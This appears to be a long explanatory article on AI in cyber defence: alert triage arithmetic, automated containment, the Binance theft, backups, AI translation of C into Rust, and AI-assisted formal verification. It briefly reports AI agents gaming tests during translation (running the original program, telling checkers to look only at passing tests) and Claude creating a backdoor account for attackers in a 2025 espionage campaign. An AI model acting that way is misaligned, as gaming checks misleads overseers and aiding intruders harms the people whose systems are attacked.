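A company's systems might record a million events a day, of which ten are malicious. If its detector recognises 99% of malicious events and raises a false alarm for only 0.1% of harmless ones, then on an average day it catches 9.9 of the ten and raises about 1,000 false alarms. Only about one alert in a hundred is real. If an analyst needs ten minutes for each alert, a day's alerts take 168 hours, which is a full eight-hour day for 21 people.

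| Change | Real alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share that are real | Analysts' hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1% | 168 |
| Detection rises to 99.9% | 10 | 1,000 | 1% | 168 |
| False alarm rate falls to 0.01% | 9.9 | 100 | 9% | 18 |
| AI dismisses 95% of false alerts and 5% of real ones | 9.4 | 50 | 16% | 10 |

Detecting more malicious events hardly changes analysts' workload, because nearly all of it comes from harmless events. Reducing false alarms makes a large difference, and AI can help with that. Most of an investigation consists of collecting facts from separate systems. One records who owns the account, another which flaws the machine has, and a third whether the engineers planned a change that night. According to theCUBE Research's *What Black Hat 2026 Revealed About the Future of Security Operations*, AI can gather this evidence and give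 the analyst a nearly complete case. Its conclusions will be poor if it lacks necessary information, for example because nobody has recorded which servers the business depends on.

Anthropic recommends that a model investigate every alert before a person sees it, with permission to read records but not to change anything. This would cover the alerts that many security teams now ignore because they fall below a certain severity. But in the last row of the table, the AI wrongly dismisses about one real alert every two days. Such a mistake matters less when the intrusion produces other events, as it usually does. An agent that tries every credential on every server produces a great many. But if an intruder uses one stolen account for its normal purpose, there are very few events, and a detector would be unlikely to catch 99% of those.

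Anthropic suggests that a company introduce such a system by picking one alert rule with many false positives, letting the model judge each alert for two weeks, and measuring how often it agrees with a human reviewer. But if only one alert in a hundred is real, a model that dismissed every alert would agree with a perfect reviewer 99% of the time and never find an intruder. The company should therefore stage some harmless attacks as well and count how many the model recognises. Anthropic mentions Atomic Red Team, a free collection of small, safe attack tests that companies already use to check whether their logs record an attack.

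### Letting software disconnect machines

Software that locks accounts or cuts machines off from the network on its own can respond faster when an attack takes hours instead of weeks, but it also acts on false alarms. If the company isolated a machine at every alert from the original detector, it would needlessly disconnect 1,000 machines a day. Even after AI triage, it would wrongly isolate about five machines for every real alert.

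Whether five mistakes for each real alert are acceptable depends on the machine. If isolating a laptop for an hour costs $50 in lost work, the company pays about $270 in mistakes for each real alert it acts on, which is well worth paying. If the machine processes payments and an hour's outage costs $100,000, the company pays about $530,000, which may be ruinous. theCUBE Research therefore recommends deciding task by task what software may do without human approval, with a threshold that reflects the consequences of a mistake. It also warns against making people approve every AI decision, since the approvals would become the new bottleneck.

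Anthropic is more cautious and wants people to make all decisions about containment, while models take notes, gather evidence and follow other leads. As with emergency updates, a company should decide in advance who may take a service offline or cancel a credential. Anthropic also suggests rehearsing five incidents in the same week instead of the usual one. A company could combine the two positions by defining in advance the few cases, such as an intrusion on an ordinary laptop, in which software acts first and a person reviews the decision afterwards.

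Attackers can also exploit automatic defences. Rose and colleagues warned in 2020 that attackers might trick a software agent into doing something the attackers weren't authorised to do themselves. Such agents may also face weaker identity checks than human administrators. An intruder who worked out what triggers isolation could set it off deliberately to shut down the company's servers.

### The Binance theft

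On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. By the company's account they had prepared for five months, and they relied mostly on deception and stolen access. The FBI blames a North Korean group, which North Korea denies. The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026) and Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, describe the stages:

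1. In June, an engineer on the team that looks after Binance's wallets searched for a developer tool and downloaded a version that the attackers had tampered with. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials. But the attackers had already learned what the engineer did and who else was on the team.
2. In September, somebody posing as a project director contacted another engineer, who was looking for a new job. After several interviews, including a video call with the supposed chief executive of a company that did not exist, the engineer downloaded a coding test that contained malicious software.
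3. On 20 October, the attackers used this engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems.
4. On 29 October, they worked from one developer's computer with credentials stolen from the other, and ran a script against the service that signs transfers. Within four minutes they had moved 233 million units of the currency XRP out of five internet-connected wallets. Bitcoin and other currencies followed.

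A signing service written in a memory-safe language and proven to meet its specification would also have signed these transfers, if that specification was to obey requests with valid credentials. The thieves didn't need to steal the wallet keys. Binance said in its first statement, *Security Incident Update*, that it had found no evidence that any had leaked.

Other North Korean thefts follow the same pattern. The Record reports that the people who stole more than $280 million from the Drift platform first approached its staff at a conference six months earlier, posing as a trading firm. The security company CertiK, quoted by Modern Consensus, says that for nearly a decade these groups' main way in has almost always been through people rather than code. This evidence covers only North Korean thieves, and they may change their methods as exploits get cheaper.

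Monitoring partly worked at Binance, but even a very good detection rate is not enough when a single successful attack can be worth billions. The company caught the June infection and says it stopped 57 suspected North Korean threats in 2026. If the October theft was the only one that got through, Binance stopped more than 98% of them and still suffered what may be the largest financial theft in history.

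Hardware-bound credentials might have made the last stage harder, since one developer's login would not have worked from the other's computer. But the attackers controlled both developers' systems and could probably have found a way round this. A limit inside the signing service looks more promising. If the service had refused to move more than $100 million an hour without approval from a second person on a separate device, at most $400 million would have been lost in four hours. The table above lists rate limits as friction because some, such as a limit on password guesses, only delay an attacker who eventually succeeds, but a limit on transfers also caps how much can be stolen before the attack is stopped. It would also delay honest customers when many of them withdrew money at once.

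Such a limit would have mattered because the response was slow, and the last theft came nearly four hours after the first. An internal alert about large transfers started the investigation, and Binance suspended withdrawals, but that alone did not stop the thieves. The company also had to devise procedures for cancelling the permissions the thieves had given themselves. It could have written and rehearsed these beforehand, as Anthropic advises for emergency measures in general.

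### Restoring from clean backups

If containment fails, the company has to rebuild its systems from backups. Townsend (2026), in *AI Turns Familiar Cyberattacks Into a Race Against Time*, reports that Steve Wallin of IBM considers recovery more urgent now because of the speed and scale of AI-assisted attacks. An intruder who takes over an administrator's account can delete any backups that account can delete, so at least one copy should be kept where no account on the main network can change or delete it.

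The copy also has to be clean, which is difficult when an intruder has been present for a long time. If a company keeps daily backups for 30 days and discovers an intruder who arrived 45 days ago, every backup may contain the intruder's malicious software. In Binance's case, restoring the wallet developers' systems to the day before the theft would have brought back the attackers' access, which dated from 20 October.

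A safer method is to reinstall the programs from their makers' original copies and restore only the data from the backup. Cabral (2026) reports in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn heist* that Binance rebuilt its systems and retired the affected engineers' credentials. Even the data may need checking. During one database theft in the 2025 espionage campaign, Claude created an extra user account so that the attackers could return. A company that reinstalled every program and then restored its table of users would also have restored that account.

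Backups are most useful against attackers who destroy or encrypt data. They can't make stolen customer records secret again or recover stolen money. Binance and its partners had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion by 3 November, roughly 45% of the loss, and the company promised to cover its customers' losses itself.

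## Rewriting code in memory-safe languages

Backups, transfer limits and closed network paths reduce what an attacker gains from a flaw without removing it. Memory-safe languages such as Rust can remove one whole kind of flaw, memory errors, but decades' worth of important software is already written in C and C++.

### A memory error in a few lines

Wallach (2026), in *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all*, illustrates the problem with a short password check. Dan Wallach manages research on memory safety at DARPA, the US military's research agency. A similar check in C looks like this:

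```c
char entered[8];            // room for eight characters
int admitted = 0;           // 0 means "no"

strcpy(entered, input);     // copies the whole input, however long
if (strcmp(entered, "s3cret") == 0) admitted = 1;
if (admitted) open_door();
```

Suppose the compiler places `admitted` directly after `entered` in memory, and a stranger types nine letters. The first eight fill the reserved space and the ninth overwrites the zero in `admitted`. C treats any number other than zero as "yes", so the door opens for a wrong password. The NGINX flaw was the same kind of mistake.

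A literal Rust version of the copying step would be:

```rust
let mut entered = [0u8; 8];
for (i, byte) in input.bytes().enumerate() {
    entered[i] = byte;      // the program halts at the ninth byte
}
```

Rust checks every position against the length of the space, so at the ninth byte the program halts with an error and the door stays shut. A Rust programmer would more likely use a text type that grows with the input, and the program would then reject a long password like any other wrong one. *The AI bugpocalypse is here. Now what?* (Cable, 2026) shows another option, in which the program requests a byte and receives "none" if the position doesn't exist.

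Rust catches other mistakes before the program ever runs:

```rust
let session = String::from("alice");
drop(session);              // gives the memory back
println!("{session}");      // the compiler rejects this line
```

Rust gives each value a single owner, and its compiler rejects code that uses a value after its owner has transferred or freed it. The equivalent C program compiles, but by the time it reads `session`, the freed memory may hold data supplied by an attacker.

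### What Rust leaves unprotected

The table follows Wallach's list of what a complete conversion to safe Rust would remove, with some everyday examples added.

| Flaw | In safe Rust |
|---|---|
| Reading or writing past the end of a space | The program halts or receives "none" |
| Using memory after giving it back, or giving it back twice | The compiler refuses |
| Treating one type of data as another | The compiler refuses |
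| Using a value that is missing | The programmer must deal with the case, but may choose to crash |
| A number too large for its space | The result is predictable but can still be wrong |
| Faulty logic or access control, such as showing one customer another's orders | Remains |
| Text that the program mistakes for a database command | Remains |
| Bad configuration and stolen passwords | Remain |
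| Attacks that exploit the processor's timing | Remain |

Crashes can be serious too. Wallach attributes an outage at the internet company Cloudflare in November 2025 to Rust code that tried to use a value that didn't exist. Code in memory-safe languages can also have security flaws, such as the Log4j flaw, which was in a library written in Java.

Wang, Paulsen and colleagues (2026), in *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust*, tested the protection on real flaws. They put 20 old vulnerabilities back into mujs, a program that runs JavaScript, then had AI agents translate it into Rust and attacked both versions. In the Rust version, 14 of the flaws were gone, four no longer corrupted memory but could still cause a crash or another failure, and two still let an attacker exhaust the program's memory for nested calls.

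This result may overstate Rust's benefits. The fourteen include two logic errors, which Rust doesn't prevent, and the model may have learned the published fixes from its training data. But none of the original memory errors still corrupted memory, which is the protection Rust is designed to provide.

Rust's guarantee of memory safety doesn't cover code marked `unsafe`. The compiler can't check some operations, such as controlling hardware, so Rust lets programmers mark a block of code and take responsibility for it. A Rust program can therefore still have C's memory-safety flaws. Wallach gives the example of C2Rust, an older tool that translates C into Rust by fixed rules. It turned a three-line greeting program into more than thirty lines of largely unsafe Rust, which still crashes in the same situation as the original.

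### What the 70% is a share of

Advocates of memory-safe languages often say that memory errors cause 70% of vulnerabilities. Wallach applies the figure to critical systems such as Chrome and Windows, citing data that Weston presented for Microsoft in 2023. The security vendor ThreatDown says the figure for Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, is a share of serious security bugs. Cable gives a range of 60–70%, and only for products written in memory-unsafe languages.

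Cable's reading is the safest. The 70% is a share of the recorded flaws in large C and C++ products, so it is a poor guide to the flaws in an online shop written in Java or PHP. It also doesn't measure how many break-ins those flaws cause. Verizon found that 31% of breaches began with an exploited flaw. Even if 70% of those flaws had been memory errors, removing them would have blocked the initial entry in only about 22% of breaches, and some of those attackers would have found another way in.

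Counting vulnerabilities understates the danger of memory errors. According to Google (2022), they made up 36% of the vulnerabilities in that year's Android security bulletins but 86% of the critical ones. They also accounted for 78% of the Android flaws that attackers were known to have exploited over the preceding few years. An attacker who can overwrite memory may gain everything the program can reach, whereas an error in access control usually exposes one kind of information.

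### Google's experience with Android

Google has the longest published record of switching languages in a large product. The first two columns of figures below come from *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (Google, 2024), *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) and Google's 2022 post. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Year | Memory errors | Share of Android vulnerabilities | Other vulnerabilities |
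|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 223 | 76% | about 70 |
| 2022 | 85 | 36% | about 150 |
| 2024 | 36 (projected from 27 by September) | 24% | about 115 |
| 2025 | – | below 20% | – |

Memory errors fell by 84% in five years, but the total number of flaws fell by only about half because other kinds became more common. That increase also lowered memory errors' share of the total, so the falling share slightly exaggerates the improvement, but the 84% drop shows that most of it is real.

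Google achieved this without rewriting Android. From about 2019 its developers wrote more and more new code in the memory-safe languages Rust, Java and Kotlin, and left most of the old C and C++ alone except to fix bugs. Google focused on making Rust and C++ work together, so that new components could call old ones. By 2025 its developers were adding slightly more Rust than C++ to Android.

Google doesn't claim that the timing proves the cause. It also improved its testing and made the memory allocator harder to attack, but it notes that other projects adopted similar tools without seeing such a change in their flaws.

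The difference in memory errors per line of code is even larger. Vander Stoep counts one memory error in about 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million, against roughly 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++. Google caught the Rust error, a buffer overflow in an image library, before release, and Android's memory allocator would have made it impossible to exploit. Weston's claim in SiliconANGLE that Google reported no new memory errors in those lines is therefore correct only for released code.

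The Rust code is younger, so people have had less time to find its flaws. Even if they had found only one in a hundred, the true density would be 20 per million lines, a fiftieth of the figure for C and C++. Unsafe blocks, which make up about 4% of Android's Rust, or about 200,000 lines, don't seem to undo the benefit. If those lines were as faulty as C, they would contain about 200 memory errors, but Google has found one.

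Switching to Rust also seems to have saved work. Vander Stoep reports that Rust changes spend about 25% less time in review than C++ changes, and that developers have to withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes of similar size.

### Does old code become safer?

Google's reason for leaving old code alone is that flaws become rarer as code ages. People find and fix them over time, and most of those they report are in new or recently changed code. If the average flaw lasts λ years before somebody finds it, the share left after *t* years is

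e^(−t/λ)

If flaws last 2.5 years on average, five-year-old code has e^(−2), or about 14%, of its original flaws left. It had 7.4 times as many when it was new, which is the figure Google gives for Android and Chromium. Longer lifetimes from a 2022 study of open-source programs give a factor of 3.4. With either figure, rewriting the oldest code would remove the fewest flaws per line, and a rewrite could introduce other kinds of mistakes.

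The flaws that AI found in NGINX and OpenBSD had survived for eighteen and twenty-seven years. At Google's rate, about one flaw in 1,300 would last eighteen years and one in 49,000 would last twenty-seven. At the slower rate, about one in 80 would last eighteen years and one in 740 would last twenty-seven. Programs have had so many flaws that a few would be likely to last this long, so these old flaws don't refute the argument.

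A bigger problem is that researchers measure a flaw's lifetime from the day a programmer introduces it to the day somebody finds it, so the average leaves out flaws that nobody finds. Suppose a new program has 100 flaws. Existing tools can find 60 of them, which have an average lifetime of 2.5 years, but can't find the other 40. After five years, new reports are 7.4 times rarer, so the program looks much safer. But 48 flaws remain, the 40 that the tools can't find and 8 of the others. A better search tool would then uncover many old flaws at once.

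Something similar may have happened to Firefox when Mozilla began searching it with newer AI models. Anthropic also warns that old code has often had the least recent scrutiny, especially if the people who wrote it have moved on. The recorded decline in flaws as code ages probably reflects both how many flaws people fixed and how hard they looked. A good test would run the same AI search over old and new code in one program and compare the flaws found per line.

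The case for writing new code in Rust still holds, because new code adds flaws whichever explanation is right. But there is less reason to assume that old code is safe enough to leave alone. If many hidden flaws remain in it, somebody has to search for them, confine the program or rewrite it.

### How AI translates a C library

Rewriting used to require years of work by programmers who knew both languages. AI can now do much of the translation. The steps below combine the methods of several projects, mainly the tool that Intel researchers describe in *IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026).

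1. **Choose the module.** Wallach would start with parsers, which turn incoming bytes into data the program can use, because they are the first code to handle a stranger's input.
2. **Build tests.** The original C program shows what the right output is for each input. Intel had Claude Mythos Preview write tests for 68 small C libraries. On average they exercised 88% of the branches, the points where a program can go one way or another. The median cost was $4.20 per library.
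3. **Translate.** Intel's tool takes one function or data structure at a time, starting with those that others depend on. It forbids unsafe code in the translation, so the compiler rejects any attempt that contains it, and the model tries again.
4. **Compare behaviour.** The tool connects the new Rust function to the remaining C code and runs the tests. If the outputs differ, it discards the translation and starts again.
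5. **Remove the unsafe parts.** While some C remains, small unsafe wrappers pass data between the two languages. They can go once no C code needs them. Other tools start with a literal translation and clean it up afterwards, as *ENCRUST* (2026) says of a system called SACTOR.
6. **Maintain the result.** Somebody who can read Rust has to look after the new library, and the programs that used the old one have to switch.

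Trust in the result depends on the tests in the second step, and a model may try to get around them. In one of Wang and colleagues' trials, an agent that had to translate a 23,000-line C program in one go ran the original program instead of translating it. On the next attempt, the agent in charge told the checking agents to look only at tests that already passed. Wang and colleagues' main method avoided this by first reducing the program to a very simple version, translating that, and then restoring one feature at a time.

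Testing a translated program requires deciding what counts as correct. If a C program that greets users by name crashes when no name is entered, a faithful translation would crash too, though it would be more sensible to handle the missing name. Old programs often have no specification other than their code, so the translator has to guess which behaviour people rely on.

### How good the translations are

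Older translation tools did badly. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *C-to-Rust Fallacy*, ran four tools released by May 2025 on 116 small C programs, each with a known memory error. Of the 464 Rust versions, 342 didn't compile at first, but an AI agent repaired most of them. The original memory error survived in 177 versions, and the tools introduced 77 new bugs. Much of the output still relied on unsafe code, so translating it into Rust gave little protection.

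Newer systems can translate C into entirely safe Rust, but the result doesn't always behave like the original. Wang and colleagues used AI agents to translate six programs of 6,000 to 23,000 lines, which run code written in languages such as JavaScript and a subset of Python. None of the translations contained unsafe code, and all passed every test the agents could see. The translations passed only 62–92% of the tests hidden from the agents. Five of the six were also slower, typically taking 28–51% longer on a test.

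Hassnain (2026), in *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C*, found the same weakness more widely. All eleven research systems with published translations that others could run had faulty ones among them. Hassnain counted 160 defects, 93 of which caused wrong results or crashes on ordinary inputs. One translated compression program replaced every byte above 127 with the same value, which would ruin most photographs. The translation system's own check had compared the program's output only after a recovery tool had repaired it.

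The systems' own checks had accepted 86 of the faulty translations. In 81 of these cases, the published check had never compared the original and translated programs on an input that would reveal the fault. This is partly good news, because tests are easier to improve than models. Hassnain recommends comparing every output on inputs that the translating model hasn't seen, and planting mistakes to test whether the check detects them.

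The largest coordinated effort is TRACTOR, short for Translating All C to Rust. DARPA (2024) announced it partly because many long-lived US military systems depend on C. The goal, according to DARPA's *TRACTOR*, is to match the quality and style of code written by a skilled Rust developer. Six teams began work in June 2025, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory tests their results. Barrett-Wilt's *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future* (2025) reports that a group of four universities received $5 million.

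Intel's researchers, who also take part in TRACTOR, tried their tool on 80 of the programme's test projects, each 150 to 3,000 lines long. 75 of the translations passed all their tests with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 70 did with GPT-5.4. When the models received no test results while translating, 73 and 63 passed.

They then translated a 112,000-line program built on libgit2, a library for tracking changes to files. This time they deliberately gave the model no tests. Translating the roughly 4,600 pieces cost about 55 cents each, or some $2,500 in total. The result compiled without any unsafe code, but some commands crashed immediately, and the model had left several file operations as empty placeholders. A developer working with an AI assistant spent eight hours and $6.50 on repairs. After that, the program's benchmark ran without crashing, and one command gave exactly the same output as the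 original on a large test case. This is encouraging for so little work, but most of the program's behaviour remains unchecked.

All these translations came from models weaker than the ones that solved Zero Energy, so current models would probably do better. Their translations will still need independent tests, because a better model can still be wrong about what an old program is supposed to do.

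### The Great Refactor

In *The Great Refactor* (August 2025), the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, proposed a $100 million national effort to use such tools to convert 100 million lines of important open-source code before 2030. A temporary non-profit would choose libraries that many programs use but few people maintain, translate them with AI, have experts check the results and help maintainers adopt them.

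IFP's budget comes to $1 a line of code. Intel's translation cost about 2 cents a line before repairs, while Wallach cites an industry estimate of $1,000 a line for conventional rewriting. IFP expects to spend roughly 70% of its budget on skilled staff, which seems sensible because checking and adoption are now harder than translating.

IFP estimates that the project would save about $2 billion. It assumes that a fix costs $3,000, that attackers exploit 0.5% of vulnerabilities at an average cost of $4.8 million, and that 70% of vulnerabilities are memory errors. Each memory error avoided would then save $27,000 on average. Savings of $2 billion would therefore require the project to avoid about 74,000 memory errors, or roughly one in every 1,350 lines of code.

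That is close to Google's historical density for C and C++, but it may be too high for old libraries whose users have been finding flaws for years. If Google is right that code has fewer flaws as it ages, with 7.4 times fewer in five-year-old code, the saving falls to about $270 million. If most of the flaws are still there but undiscovered, the original estimate may be more accurate.

IFP acknowledges that attackers would turn to other weaknesses, and that organisations that never install updates would gain nothing. Its plan also depends on maintainers, some of whom don't know Rust. A volunteer who has maintained a C library for twenty years may not want responsibility for 50,000 lines of unfamiliar, machine-written code.

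### Hardware that keeps C within bounds

Another approach is to leave the C code almost as it is and change the processor. In ordinary C, a pointer is an address in memory. CHERI, short for Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions, adds to each pointer the limits of the memory it may use. Developers recompile the program for a CHERI processor, which checks these limits whenever the program uses a pointer.

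In the password check, the pointer to `entered` would carry a limit of eight bytes. The processor would stop the copy at the ninth byte, before it reached `admitted`. The program would still crash, so an attacker could interrupt the service but could not use the overflow to get past the check. Such limits would protect an entire C program without anyone having to translate it and prove that the translation behaves the same.

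Apple already sells a weaker form of hardware protection in the iPhone 17 and M5 Macs. It gives each block of memory and each pointer a four-bit tag, and halts the program if the two don't match. Four bits allow only sixteen tags, so if tags were random, a stray pointer would match by chance about 6% of the time, and an attacker who could try twenty times would have a 72% chance of at least one match. Each failure causes a crash that defenders can notice, but tagging only slows a patient AI agent. The limits CHERI sets on each pointer don't depend on a secret that an attacker could guess.

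The drawback of hardware protection such as CHERI is that it requires new hardware, and Wallach asks what should happen to all the computers that already exist. Many of them can run a Rust library after a software update, but a company that wanted CHERI would have to replace the machine. CHERI therefore suits products whose maker controls both the processor and the software, especially if they contain a lot of C that would be hard to translate.

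Memory-safe languages and hardware defences can also be used together. Arvinte and Cornelius point out that code which controls hardware directly can't be written entirely in safe Rust, and recommend memory tagging as a second layer. Wallach adds that hardware could help against timing attacks, which switching languages doesn't prevent.

### Whether to rewrite what already exists

Weston calls for using AI's productivity to make software safer, both by converting existing code and by writing new code. Mozilla helped pioneer Rust, but says it can't stop all other work to rewrite decades of C++, especially since Rust prevents only some kinds of flaw. Anthropic sees no need to rewrite existing C and C++, though it calls AI-assisted rewrites "increasingly viable".

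AI has weakened Mozilla's objection without removing it. At Intel's price, translating a browser with 10 million lines of C++ would cost about $230,000. If reviewers could check 200 lines an hour, the review would take 50,000 hours, or about a year for thirty people. Microsoft could afford this work much more easily than Mozilla could. Meanwhile, programmers would keep changing the C++ version. Every translation result above also concerns C, a simpler language than C++.

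A full rewrite would also discard some of what the developers have learned from years of use. The new code would have no memory errors outside its unsafe blocks, but it could contain new logic errors, like the 93 that Hassnain found on ordinary inputs. A mistranslated access check could be worse than the memory error that the rewrite removed.

These objections are much weaker for a single module. Anthropic suggests having a model convert a self-contained piece of C, with tests, while a person checks that the new code behaves the same. Chromium's developers have already replaced the browser's parsers for PNG images, JSON data and web fonts with Rust versions. Cable makes a similar case for rewriting widely used libraries in which people keep finding the same kinds of flaw, since one rewrite could make many future repairs unnecessary.

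The practical disagreement is about how much code to rewrite beyond the most exposed modules. For NGINX, the code that rewrites web addresses would be a good place to start, because it handles text from strangers and developers can compare its output with the C version's on millions of sample addresses. Code that reads the administrator's own settings could stay in C for longer, because an outsider normally can't supply its input.

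## Proving that critical software is correct

Formal verification proves that a program has a stated property for every input, whereas comparing a Rust module with its C original on millions of sample addresses tests only those addresses. Verification can also rule out mistakes that Rust allows, such as faulty access control, if someone specifies the correct behaviour exactly.

### A proof about five lines of C

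Verifying a program requires a *specification* of what it should do and a *proof*, which is a chain of logical steps showing that the code meets the specification. A separate program, the *checker*, accepts the proof only if every step follows from the ones before.

This C function copies a message of `len` bytes into a buffer with room for `cap` bytes and drops whatever doesn't fit:

```c
void copy(char *buf, size_t cap, const char *msg, size_t len) {
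    size_t n = len < cap ? len : cap;   // the smaller of the two
    for (size_t i = 0; i < n; i++)
        buf[i] = msg[i];
}
```

The most urgent property is that the function never writes outside the buffer. In symbols, for every `len` and `cap`, and for every position i that the function writes to,

0 ≤ i < cap

A full specification also states what the buffer contains afterwards. If buf′ is the buffer after the call, then

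buf′[i] = msg[i] for every i < min(len, cap)

and all later positions keep their old contents. Both properties assume that the two sizes are correct and that the message and the buffer don't overlap in memory. Any program that calls the function needs its own proof that it respects these conditions.

Trying every input is hopeless. There are 256⁸ different eight-byte messages, and a computer that tested a billion of them a second would need about 585 years. A proof deals with all of them at once by means of a *loop invariant*, a statement that stays true however often the loop has run. Here the invariant is that i ≤ n and that the first i bytes are already in place. The proof has to establish three things:

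1. The invariant holds at the start, when i is 0 and the function has copied nothing.
2. Each pass preserves it. The loop continues only while i < n, and n is at most `cap`, so the next write lands inside the buffer. Then i rises by one, which still leaves it no greater than n, and one more byte is in place.
3. The loop ends. Since i rises by one each time, it reaches n, and the first n bytes are then in place.

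Suppose the programmer had typed `i <= n` by mistake. A test with a five-letter message and an eight-byte buffer would probably pass, because the extra byte would still land inside the buffer. The proof would fail at the second step, because `i` could now equal `cap`, which is one position past the end of the buffer. The NGINX flaw would have blocked a proof in the same way, because the proof would have had to show that the server reserved at least as much space as it filled, which was false.

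### Three kinds of guarantee

| Guarantee | For the copying function | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No crashes or memory errors | It never writes outside the buffer | It could copy the wrong bytes, or none at all |
| Match with a full specification | It also puts the right bytes in the right places | The specification could be wrong |
| Either of these up to a size limit | The same, but only for messages below the limit | Longer messages could cause an error |

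Size limits make proofs easier, and for small limits some tools can check every case without anyone supplying an invariant. But the Firefox table flaw needed more than 65,535 rows, so checking every table with up to 1,000 rows would have missed it. A limit doesn't cause the check to miss flaws if the program rejects anything larger.

### From 20 person-years to a few weeks

The best-known verified program is seL4, a *microkernel*, the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart. Its developers proved that the code does exactly what its specification requires. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), the proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of C. At that rate, verifying a browser with 10 million lines would take about 23,000 person-years.

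Automated tools helped, but they often could not finish a proof unless someone supplied the right loop invariants and other hints. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) notes that most programmers have never learned the logic needed to write these.

AI can now supply most of these steps, and its errors matter less here than elsewhere. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) points out that it doesn't matter if a model invents nonsense, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. The two most common checkers are Rocq and Lean. *Lean* (De Moura, 2026) describes Lean's trusted core as small and adds that other programs can recheck its proofs. A sound checker rejects every false step, whereas a weak test can pass bad code written by an AI agent translating C into Rust.

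AI's ability to help prove software correct has improved quickly. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* found that an early version of Claude Code could complete many difficult proof steps but needed an expert as its "project manager". In July 2025, a blockchain developer spent four person-weeks proving by hand that every accepted transaction could pay its fees. The developer now thinks AI agents could do more than 95% of that proof, according to category.xyz.

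### The 123 libraries

The largest demonstration so far is Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), a joint project with the company Theorem. It started from fuzz tests in OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for testing open-source software, and turned them into statements about all inputs:

1. It compiled each test program, including the library code, for RISC-V, a processor design with a fairly simple set of instructions.
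2. It converted the outcome that the test expects into a formal property. For any input under 64 MB, the program must exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.
3. Claude wrote a proof, and Rocq checked it.
4. If a bug made the property false, Claude could patch the code and prove the property for the patched version.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude produced no-crash proofs for 239 test programs from 123 libraries in a few weeks. Anthropic is also publishing specifications for programs it could not prove crash-free, so the 239 are the successes from a larger group.

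Some libraries had to be patched before they could be proved correct. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), Claude prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. A few of the 123 libraries may account for most of these bugs, so the total doesn't show how many could be proved correct without patches. A proof about a patched library protects only people who install the patched version.

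The proofs come to about 180 million lines, 900 times as many as for seL4. That comparison makes the new work look more impressive than it is, because machine-written proofs can be long-winded and seL4's developers proved that it meets a full specification. Nearly all of Anthropic's proofs concern the first kind of guarantee in the table, up to a size limit. One exception is the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, which Claude proved correct against the published standard for its data format.

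The guarantee also applies only to a simplified computer. The project modelled each program as a single thread with a fixed amount of memory and no libraries loaded while it runs. Most people use this software on x86 or ARM processors and with a different standard C library. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) shows how much harder verification is on x86. The routine that compares two pieces of text takes 14 instructions in the RISC-V setting and 316 in the x86 version that Leip's team had to analyse. The team began in mid-September and by the end of October had proved a security property of a complete x86 program, assuming one specific processor and some cooperation from the operating system.

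So there is no proof yet for libexpat on an ordinary laptop. Laptop users still benefit from the bug fixes, because a mistake in the C source usually affects every kind of processor.

### Microsoft, Signal and Galois

Microsoft uses proofs to verify code in SymCrypt, the cryptographic library in Windows and its Azure cloud service. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* explains that developers write new algorithms in safe Rust, then prove in Lean that the code matches the published standard. Rust rules out most memory errors, so developers can focus the proofs on whether the code gives the right answers. The first releases cover SHA-3, which computes digital fingerprints of data, and ML-KEM, a post-quantum method for agreeing on a key, according to Microsoft Research's *How Rust, Lean, Aeneas, and AI agents are helping scale formal verification*. Son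 Ho of the SymCrypt team says, "We are verifying code faster than we can write it" (Lean, 2026).

David Weston told SiliconANGLE that AI agents had brought Microsoft a "massive production increase" in proving software correct. One proof attempt exposed a bug that Weston thinks would have been catastrophic if shipped, although the code had passed every test and a review by human experts. Weston says Apple had a similar case. Two cases can't show how often proof attempts find bugs that testing missed, but both involved code that had already been tested unusually carefully.

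The security firm Cryspen helped the developers of Signal, the encrypted messaging app, prove that the core of the app's new post-quantum code never halts with an error. In April 2026 Signal, the Beneficial AI Foundation and the organisation behind Lean announced Signal Shot, a public effort to verify the whole protocol and its Rust code. According to de Moura, they plan to translate the Rust into Lean and prove the translation correct with AI's help.

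Google DeepMind published its own result in November, in *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026). The researchers worked on the compiled machine code for ARM processors, the kind in most phones. They proved, among other things, that a thief who steals today's keys can't read earlier messages and that a conversation becomes secure again after such a theft. They call these the first proofs to connect such guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used cryptographic protocol.

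The AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which a proof checker can verify without human review. But people have to trust about 26,000 lines that describe the processor and define "secure". At 200 lines an hour, a reviewer would need 130 hours to check them. That is feasible for an app with more than 100 million users, but 26,000 lines is three times as many as seL4 itself contains. The description of the processor can be reused for other programs, though.

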